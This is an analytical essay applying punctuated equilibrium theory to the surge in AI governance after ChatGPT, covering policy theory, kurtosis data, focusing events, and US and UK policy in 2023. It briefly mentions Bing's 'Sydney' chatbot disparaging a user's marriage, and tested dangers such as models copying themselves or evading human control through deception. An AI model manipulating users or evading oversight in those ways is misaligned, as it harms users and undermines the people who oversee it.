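# Punctuated equilibrium theory and the surge in AI governance after ChatGPT

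## How the theory explains stability and sudden policy change

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in the early 1990s to explain how government policy changes. They studied long histories of issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco, and noticed that policy on most issues changes only slightly for years or decades (stasis) but occasionally changes a great deal in a short time (a punctuation). Earlier theories usually explained only one of these well, and Baumgartner and Jones wanted a single theory in which the same institutions produce both. AI policy looks like a natural case. Governments seemed to move slowly on AI until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of 2023, the US had issued an executive order on AI, governments had held an international summit, and EU negotiators had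 reached a political agreement on a statute.

The theory takes its name and pattern from the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that most species appear abruptly, on a geological timescale, and then hardly change until they die out (Shockley, 2017, *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*). Baumgartner and Jones based their mechanism on political institutions and the limits of human attention rather than on biology.

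### From a quiet subsystem to a punctuation

A person thinks consciously about one thing at a time, and a president or a legislature can settle only a few prominent issues at once. Governments therefore delegate thousands of issues to policy subsystems, which are the specialists, agencies and interest groups that handle an issue out of public view (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*). Subsystems change policy in small steps because the people in them bargain with each other and have little reason to reopen the basic questions.

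Sometimes a single interest runs the subsystem, making it a policy monopoly. The monopoly is supported by an institution responsible for the issue and by a policy image, the shared way people understand the issue, which is part fact and part emotion. American nuclear power after the Second World War had both. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes an image of cheap energy, jobs and independence from imported oil, supported by a federal agency, friendly congressional committees and private-sector experts. Critics could be told that the matter was technical and largely settled, so pressure for change tended to die down. This process is called negative feedback, and it works much as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature.

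In the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists began to talk about safety instead. Baumgartner and Jones do not think such a reversal requires anyone's preferences to change. A legislator who has always cared about both cheap power and safety may vote differently when attention shifts to safety. The new image also gave outsiders a reason to get involved, and the American system offered them many policy venues (institutions with authority to decide on an issue). Opponents used public hearings on reactor licenses, more congressional committees took an interest, and by the 1970s critical news articles were starting to outnumber favorable ones. Newcomers brought more coverage, which drew in more newcomers. While this positive feedback lasts, a fairly small event can have large effects on policy.

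A push for reform can still fail, since opponents often weaken it when the decision is made. But if the newcomers win, they usually rewrite the rules and set up new bodies, which remain after the public has lost interest. The altered subsystem then goes back to working quietly. The same process can entrench a policy that people later regret. Enthusiasm in the 1940s created the nuclear monopoly, and when opinion turned about twenty years later, the policy was too far advanced to reverse easily.

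Baumgartner and colleagues use US federal crime policy as a quantitative example. Before the late 1960s, the federal government played a fairly modest part in crime policy. Around 1968, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act that year. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, or about 26% a year. Afterwards, the three measures stopped moving together and the issue returned to its policy subsystem.

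Crime was rising and riots had swept many cities, so the government was responding to a real problem. Notably, the press, the public and Congress all turned to it at once. Baumgartner and colleagues do not single out any of the three as the first cause, and treat attention from each as increasing attention from the others. This seems right, but the example is better evidence that attention rose together than that each group influenced the others. Attention would have followed much the same pattern if the riots had driven each group separately.

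### Measuring punctuations

Any single case may be an exception, so researchers also look at the distribution of many yearly changes. The usual statistic is kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Higher values mean that most changes are tiny and a few are enormous, with not many in between.

Suppose a program's budget changes twenty times: nine times by +1%, nine times by −1%, once by +20% and once by −20%. The average change is zero. The variance is (18 × 1 + 2 × 400) / 20 = 40.9, and the mean fourth power is (18 × 1 + 2 × 160,000) / 20 = 16,000.9. The kurtosis is 16,000.9 divided by 40.9², or about 9.6. If the budget had instead risen by roughly 6.4% ten times and fallen by the same percentage ten times, the variance would be the same but the kurtosis would be only 1. Kurtosis therefore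 measures how unevenly change arrives rather than how much of it there is.

The normal distribution is the benchmark because a national government faces thousands of largely unrelated problems, some getting worse and some better, and the sum of many independent changes tends towards a normal distribution. If a government responded to each problem in proportion, its policy changes would be roughly normally distributed. But real governments face institutional friction, the difficulty of turning attention into a decision, which is low for a speech and high for a statute. Friction suppresses the response to small problems, so pressure builds, as it does between tectonic plates, until the government makes a large change.

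In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009), Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues tested this on 32 data series of government and political activity, 13 from the United States, 12 from Belgium and 7 from Denmark. For most series, they sorted items such as news stories, bills, laws and budget lines into policy topics and calculated how each topic's share changed from year to year. They expected every series to have higher kurtosis than a normal distribution, and kurtosis to rise from inputs (elections, news coverage) through policy processes (hearings, bills, laws) to budgets, where decisions are hardest to make. The table gives some of their results, with kurtosis first and then L-kurtosis, a related measure that is less sensitive to single outliers. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

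| Activity | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| National elections | 8.2 / 0.25 (presidential) | 5.7 / 0.25 | 9.0 / 0.14 |
| Laws | 21.0 / 0.25 | 13.6 / 0.26 (bills and reports) | 15.5 / 0.29 |
| Budgets | 66.5 / 0.48 (by category) | 198.3 / 0.49 (appropriations) | 57.8 / 0.64 |

None of the 32 series is normally distributed, and in all three countries budgets are far more punctuated than anything else. The evidence for the middle step, from inputs to processes, is weaker than the study's summary suggests. On L-kurtosis, which the study treats as the more accurate measure, the American input and process series both average about 0.26. American executive orders, which need one signature, score 0.25, the same as American statutes. Belgian executive orders, which need the agreement of the whole cabinet, score higher (0.32), but the Belgian data cover only ten yearly changes.

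News coverage is also hard to explain by friction. Editors can switch topics easily, yet the *New York Times* series has a kurtosis of 26.9, higher than that of American laws. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues accept that friction is only part of the explanation and that imitation and fashion can produce the same pattern. We therefore can't tell from kurtosis alone whether a burst of policy released pressure that had built up for years or came from imitation or fashion.

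They also found that increases are more extreme than decreases. Governments move into new areas faster than they leave old ones, partly because agencies and budget commitments remain after the problems that justified them are gone. They warn that the argument for using a normal distribution as the benchmark does not apply to a single policy area, where one shock can dominate the data. To tell whether one young issue has had a punctuation, researchers have to trace its policy images, venues and institutions directly.

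### Focusing events

What starts the process? Sometimes it is a slow accumulation of small things, and sometimes a single blow. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the agenda of the US government, introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely. It could mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997 into something researchers could measure. On Birkland's definition the event

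- is sudden;
- is relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- has harms that are or could be concentrated in a definable place or community of interest;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

Simultaneous knowledge matters because officials and established interests get no head start in preparing their account of what happened. Suddenness has a similar effect because it causes alarm before anyone has worked out what a remedy would cost. Even so, an event that meets every condition is only a *potential* focusing event. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, acknowledges that the approach can only be applied in retrospect, since nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects have appeared. Birkland's own studies looked for those effects over the following two years. Many disasters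 produce a burst of coverage but no new policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Birkland would exclude symbols and personal experiences from the concept of a focusing event because they do not happen at a definite time and place. Whether something like the release of ChatGPT counts as one therefore depends largely on whose definition one uses.

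The COVID-19 pandemic shows how far the effects can diverge from the definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) counted mentions of COVID-19 and several earlier diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. It compared these counts with worldwide case numbers in six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks, using negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts. It found that an increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more *Times* stories. The comparable figures for SARS were 16% and 32%.

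These percentages are probably too low. They appear to be the regression coefficients (0.706 and 3.394) read directly as percentages. With the logarithmic link usual in this type of model, the coefficients would imply about a doubling and a thirtyfold rise. The estimates rest on only nine months of the pandemic, but their direction is not in doubt.

Yet COVID-19 fails most of Birkland's conditions. It was rare and plainly harmful, but it was global, and it took weeks to reach the United States. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration acted on testing on January 4, two days before the first *Times* report, and wide coverage came only in February and March. Congress passed eleven related laws by the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief act. DeLeo and colleagues judge that these laws mostly softened the damage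 and did little to prevent another pandemic. They suggest that a crisis that builds quickly and then lasts can create several opportunities for policy, while a hurricane might create one. The case seems to show that Birkland's definition is useful for describing an event but is a poor predictor of the attention it will get, and that Congress can pass many laws without changing its approach.

### Rival expectations

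Kingdon's own theory emphasizes timing more. Problems, proposals and political conditions develop more or less independently, in what Kingdon calls streams. When they line up, a policy window opens, a short period in which advocates have an unusual chance to get a proposal adopted. Those who succeed should be the ones who already had a proposal and a sympathetic government when the problem became prominent. This is compatible with most of Baumgartner and Jones's account (they themselves describe 1968 as an open window), but it does not require the collapse of a monopoly, and it explains less about what happens after the window closes.

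The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In his 1972 issue-attention cycle, experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. The public then becomes alarmed and euphorically hopes for quick solutions, realizes what they would cost, and gradually loses interest. In the long final stage, another issue has taken over. Downs therefore thought attention seldom lasts long enough to see a policy through. But he allowed that institutions created near the peak may keep operating afterwards, and Cairney cites later work by Peters and Hogwood that found government reorganizations clustering in periods of high public concern. A fall in headlines is therefore consistent with both Downs's account and that of Baumgartner and Jones. Distinguishing between them requires checking whether the new laws and agencies survive and still do anything.

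Policy on a new technology might also expand by moderate steps as the technology spreads, and an apparent burst might be a few of those steps that happened in the same year. Budget scholars long held a similar view, called incrementalism. The budget data are evidence against it as a general rule, but it may well be true of particular issues.

The worry about punctuated equilibrium theory is that it can fit any of these outcomes, since almost any history can be divided into quiet years of stasis and busy years of punctuation. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that they cannot predict when punctuations will come or how they will turn out, and claim accurate prediction only for the system as a whole. Shockley concludes that the theory mainly describes how policy changes and does not supply the causes, which was also Gould's view of the original theory in biology. This is perhaps a little harsh,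 since images and venues are causes of a sort, but it is hard to predict which new image will succeed.

People have also pushed hard for change without a punctuation following. Tobacco is the most interesting case because Baumgartner, in a recorded explanation of the theory, uses it as a leading example of collapse, in which an industry seemed untouchable until its product's image went from glamorous to catastrophic. Givel (2008), in *Assessing Material and Symbolic Variations in Punctuated Equilibrium and Public Policy Output*, examined what US states did about tobacco between 1990 and 2006. Some policies stayed flat, some rose linearly, and some fluctuated around a gentle upward trend. Most of the change was symbolic, with partial exceptions for retail licensing, higher taxes and clean indoor air laws.

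Both accounts could be true, since Baumgartner describes a worldwide shift in opinion over several decades, while Givel covers seventeen years of state decisions. But Givel (2010), in *The Evolution of the Theoretical Foundations of Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, points out that most research reporting punctuations had measured the tone of media coverage, whereas some of the studies that found none had measured government action. Anyone applying the theory to a new issue should therefore measure media tone and government action separately, and should say beforehand how large a change in government action would count as a punctuation.

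## 2016 to mid-2023: slow policymaking, then a new view of AI

Governments were writing AI policy well before ChatGPT. By the end of 2022, dozens of countries had published national AI strategies, American state legislators had introduced about 150 bills, and China had issued rules for AI-generated media. Policy activity was growing fast, but there were hardly any binding rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the kind behind ChatGPT. Whether these years count as stasis therefore depends on what one measures. The policy image is harder to judge, and the best evidence on it comes from Washington.

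Givel's results suggest that researchers should decide in advance how large a policy change must be to count as a punctuation. A reasonable threshold here is enforceable duties on developers of general-purpose models, provided the duties remain in force after the attention that produced them fades. This excludes speeches, strategies and bills that never pass.

Few studies, if any, apply punctuated equilibrium theory directly to AI policy, and several political scientists working on AI have used Kingdon's multiple streams framework. Two works apply the term to the technology instead. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the development of AI since 1943 into five eras separated by sudden breakthroughs, and *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) uses the term for jumps in measured performance. Evidence about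 stasis in AI policy therefore has to come from research designed to answer other questions.

### Was AI policy static before ChatGPT?

Canada and China published national AI strategies in 2017, and the US launched its American AI Initiative by executive order in 2019. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the nonbinding AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. The principles cover matters such as transparency and accountability. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, but most governments went no further than publishing strategies.

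China fits this account poorly because its government had decided to regulate generative AI before the burst of 2023, and for reasons of its own. Its rules on "deep synthesis", dated November 25, 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, covered services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Providers had to label certain content and verify their users' identities. These duties applied to services rather than to the underlying models, so the rules only partly meet the threshold.

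In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analyzed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. They came mainly from the executive branch and totaled about 2,300 pages. Schiff coded their paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned, and for three ways of framing AI. The innovation frame appeared in 59 documents, the ethics frame in 57 and the geopolitics frame in 37.

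The details of the documents suggest that ethics mattered less than innovation, although these counts make the two look almost equally important. About 96% of the focusing events in the documents were what Schiff calls "traditional", such as technical advances and military competition. Only ten documents mentioned even one protest, scandal or disaster, although the press had covered wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Agencies often justified ethical measures economically, for example by arguing that trustworthy AI would attract more customers. They also called for public participation but mostly recommended experts from government and industry.

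The policy image was thus roughly that AI is a source of growth and national strength, with side effects that experts can manage. This conclusion calls for caution because Schiff did all the coding alone and executive agencies may simply be reluctant to write about scandals. Members of Congress were more balanced. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff collected 1,477 of their tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and found the innovation frame in 417 and the ethics frame in 413. Public attention to AI tended to precede congressional attention when people discussed AI in general or its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

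Incidents did matter below the level of national strategy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits them with several policy changes, including opposition to a discriminatory visa algorithm in the UK and a California law requiring bots to identify themselves. This is compatible with Schiff's finding, since a scandal can produce a narrow rule without changing the national strategy.

Much of the early American lawmaking took place in the states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, count over 150 state bills on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022. Only five of the enacted measures they identified regulated AI, as opposed to, say, setting up a task force. They studied four cases closely, and each concerned particular uses of AI:

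- **Idaho, 2019.** The bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. An early version required proof that the software was free of bias. After objections, the Republican sponsor dropped this and kept a requirement to open the software to public inspection, which passed unanimously. The trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped to draft the bill.
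- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Some Republicans opposed a later amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021.** A law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote after a debate about racial discrimination.
- **Colorado, 2022.** A law pausing new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics gave evidence, all in favor.

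Jacobson and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call subsystem shopping. AI had no policy subsystem of its own, so advocates could attach it to whichever existing one suited them, such as education rather than criminal justice. This makes the theory hard to apply in its simple form, because critics of AI, unlike critics of American nuclear power, had no monopoly to break. The lack of binding rules may mean only that nobody had yet built an institution to write them. The period is also too short to be a strong example of stasis, since OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an early general-purpose model, only in 2020, and a new product can easily go two or three years without rules.

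Some of the demand for regulation predated ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 responses. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. Only about 2% responded, so legislators who already cared about AI are probably overrepresented, but the answers still show that at least some legislators were worried about AI before ChatGPT.

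### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a free research preview. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, then a record for a consumer application, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on a newer OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and disparaged his marriage. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. The episode did little damage, but it showed readers that a large company had released a product it did not fully control.

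The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter on March 22. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm. Signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. No pause followed. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

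Timnit Gebru and colleagues at the DAIR Institute instead criticized the letter for distracting from harms already occurring, such as bias and misinformation. The two camps existed before ChatGPT, and in 2021 *Bridging the Gap* had urged them to cooperate on policy, but they now had a larger audience.

On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, along with an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry. Altman called regulation "essential" and proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. On May 30, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did the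 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement called for no specific action, which probably made it easier for the companies' heads to sign than the March letter.

The letter and the statement are better described as mobilization after a focusing event than as focusing events themselves. Their organizers chose the timing and wrote the text to tell an audience already paying attention what the problem was. Similar warnings in the 2010s had achieved much less. Stephen Hawking and Musk both warned publicly about advanced AI, but Schiff found hardly any trace of such warnings in the federal documents. The comparison isn't clean, because the 2023 signatories included the people building the systems, but it suggests that experts needed something like ChatGPT before their warnings got attention.

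### How far the image changed

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund 2024) reports a tenfold rise in news attention to AI, based on 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. This figure could be too high because the researchers gathered the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages. More relevant to the policy image, journalists increasingly associated AI with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders. Most earlier studies had found coverage to be positive overall.

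Officials' opinions moved in the same direction. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023:

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
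| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

These are large changes for a single year, particularly among Republicans. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other influences. The second survey also coincided with the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, so the effect of ChatGPT can't be separated from the effect of the campaigning that followed.

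In Congress, the new image of AI entered the debate before it affected the drafting of bills. Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, identifies the new division between "near-term" and "existential" risks as the major shift of the preceding months. Bills in the previous Congress had mostly dealt with discrimination, privacy, manipulation and similar problems, which were only now labelled near-term. The hearings also revived the idea of a licensing agency, an "FDA for AI". But members reintroduced most of the older bills on Lenhart's list with no major changes relating to generative AI.

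Evidence from Sweden helps test the American account. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 and politicians wrote 14. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the eleven pieces that centered on long-term or existential risk, and a single mathematician was responsible for four of the eleven. Politicians wrote none of them. None of the fifteen pieces by computer scientists centered on long-term risk.

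Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, rather than a political one, was leading the debate. This seems right for the opinion pages, but the authorship figures cover more than two decades, so they cannot show that academics took over after ChatGPT or that anyone in government was persuaded. More surprisingly, pieces about short-term risks increased much more after the release than pieces about long-term ones. At least in Sweden, the new image of AI was mostly of a technology causing problems now, with extinction as a minority theme.

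In Britain, the threat to humanity seems to have had more influence. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the UK government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as an existential threat. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, did not accept the new image. They called the reaction a familiar "tech panic" based on exaggerated harms and urged policymakers to hold off on new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic passed.

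### Was ChatGPT a focusing event?

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as both a focusing event and a media event, carefully staged to attract attention. This overstates how much OpenAI staged the launch, since the release was fairly low-key and the attention came from people trying the product. Whether the launch was a focusing event depends on how strictly one applies Birkland's definition.

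ChatGPT came suddenly from the public's point of view. It spread faster than any previous product, including the image generators that had attracted attention earlier in 2022.

ChatGPT fits Birkland's definition least well on harm. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* observes that the policy window opened before most of the truly harmful large-scale capabilities had appeared. The definition does allow an event that only reveals the possibility of future harm. But an oil spill shows that spills are dangerous by causing damage, whereas ChatGPT showed a capability, and people then had to argue that it, or a later version of it, would be dangerous. This left much more room for disagreement about what the event meant.

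The victims are also hard to define. Teachers worried about cheating and illustrators about their income, and either group might count as a community of interest. But the extinction statement concerned a risk to everyone, not a concentrated harm.

Policymakers and the public learned of ChatGPT at virtually the same time, and anyone with an internet connection could try it. But Birkland cares about simultaneity because it denies established interests a head start, and here one of those interests had built the product and chosen the release date. ChatGPT therefore meets this condition literally but doesn't really fulfill its purpose. It looks like a potential focusing event on a generous reading, and is closer to Kingdon's looser idea of a symbol that suddenly catches on. Like COVID-19, it drew enormous attention despite the imperfect fit.

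Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) give a different account in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, centred on the industry's head start. They call the launch of ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI a focusing event, but argue that it accelerated the concentration of power in large technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three streams and argue that these companies influence all four. Whereas a new image of danger helped outsiders weaken the nuclear industry, leading AI companies endorsed the image of danger themselves in 2023 and offered to help write the rules.

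There is some support for this view. In *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024), 15 of the 17 experts interviewed named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large companies, argues in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that official interest in existential risk strengthened government's ties with the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and industry-led. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh have since extended their argument. *Big Tech Doesn't Just Build the Tools, It Shapes the Rules*, an August 2026 article from the National University of Singapore, reports that they had expected more clashes between governments and technology companies, but Taeihagh describes the relationship as having moved towards "symbiosis".

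Interviews and arguments of this kind are better evidence that companies had influence than of what they wanted. Altman's support for licensing could have been sincere, strategic or both, and a license would have imposed costs on OpenAI as well as on smaller rivals. A company that mainly wanted goodwill would probably support regulation in general but resist it once a legislature proposed something binding and expensive, although a sincere company might also object to a particular bill.

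## The second half of 2023: how attention became policy

Between July and December 2023, the White House, the British government and the EU all turned the new attention to AI into policy. All three had been working on AI before ChatGPT, so any estimate of what the attention added has to exclude what officials would probably have done anyway.

### United States: promises, then an order

The White House began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. On July 21, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to them. In the announcement, reprinted in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration also said it was already preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies, including Nvidia,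 IBM and Palantir, joined on September 12. By then the White House was describing the commitments as "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test major new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. They would guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), share information about risks, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such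 as cancer and climate change.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any yet released. This excluded GPT-4, which had caused much of the alarm. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to lapse once regulations covered the same issues.

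Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30. Parts of it continued older work. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) traces the order to the White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to a guide to managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. NIST published the guide in January 2023, too soon after ChatGPT's release for the chatbot to have influenced it much. The order's sections on discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI would probably have appeared in some form without ChatGPT.

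The clearest addition was a duty on developers of what the order calls dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The last example is striking because such dangers rarely came up in the federal documents that Schiff studied.

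A president can't make new law by order and has to use powers that Congress has already granted. For the reporting duty, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president authority over industry for national defense. Companies had to tell the government about

- their training of such models, current and planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
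- the results of safety tests, and what they had done about the dangers found.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in just under twelve days. Biden also had the Commerce Department propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. For this he used emergency economic powers under a national emergency over foreign hacking declared in 2015.

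Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that no model had yet passed 10^26 operations and that GPT-4 was just below. Like the July commitments, the reporting duty was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. It met the first half of the threshold for a punctuation proposed earlier, because it was an enforceable duty on developers of general-purpose models. But it was narrow, since the order set no standard that a model had to pass, and until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies only had to report the results of tests they had chosen to run. The duty failed the second half of the threshold, durability, when the next president revoked the order in January 2025.

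Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies. Harris and Jaikaran count more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities, including 27 actions in the section on safety and security. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models, and the Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for detecting whether a model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The White House science office was to design a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy from companies that followed it. Biden could only encourage independent regulators to take part.

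Congress had plenty of interest in AI, but by the end of the year it had passed no comprehensive law, and only the president had acted. From September, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of closed-door forums with executives, researchers and advocates, and members introduced many bills. The White House document on the July commitments had said that managing the risks would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

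### United Kingdom: a new institution, but no new rules

British policy changed direction more visibly. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the government had consistently preferred since 2016 to rely on existing regulators and to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It kept to this approach in its March 2023 White Paper, acknowledging that foundation models might be very important but calling it "premature to take specific regulatory action" and warning of stifling innovation. It also set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to build British capabilities and encourage adoption.

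In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. The government refocused the taskforce on safety and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. The government then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" meaning the most capable models) and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

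In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The committee thought that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. This sequence fits Kingdon's theory well, because the proposal went unused for five years until it was taken up in response to a more urgent problem, which the committee had played down.

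The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration recognized risks from frontier AI, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the need to cooperate on them, but it did not bind them to any specific action. The next day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies went further, though China was not among them. They recognized the importance of governments and developers working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Participants also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, and agreed to hold more summits.

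The British AI Safety Institute was the first government body of its kind, with a budget far larger than its American and EU equivalents. Its job was to test advanced models and warn the government of dangerous capabilities. The US announced its own AI Safety Institute, within NIST, at the same time. Neither institute could block a release, and both depended on companies for access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later praised the British institute for running large-scale tests as soon as the company provided a model.

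Prime Minister Sunak did not propose binding rules at the summit. In a speech shortly before it, he said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak "inaction man" for warning of national security risks and then declining to legislate.

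Cheung sees the British shift as a response to a perceived crisis, and also suggests that the power to set the digital agenda is becoming a distinct kind of political power. The dates support the crisis explanation. ChatGPT had been out for nearly four months when the White Paper appeared, yet the government had kept its old approach. The shift came between late March and June, during the pause letter, the meeting with the companies and the extinction statement. Governments take months to write white papers, so some of the delay may just have been drafting time. But in Britain the new product seems to have mattered less than what prominent people said about it. The government changed its diplomacy, spending and organization, but kept almost the same approach to regulation.

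Others objected to the choice of problem. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) examined the first international initiatives on generative AI, namely the Bletchley summit, OECD reports, and the G7's Hiroshima process, through which seven rich democracies discussed common principles. It found that a few developed countries dominated these initiatives, which treated generative AI mostly as a matter of managing risks. The initiatives paid little attention to the technology's purpose and gave the public a small role, even though the public was using it widely. *Governance fix for generative AI?* explains that the term "governance fix" adapts the older idea of a technological fix, in which engineers offer a quick solution to a social problem without asking the people affected.

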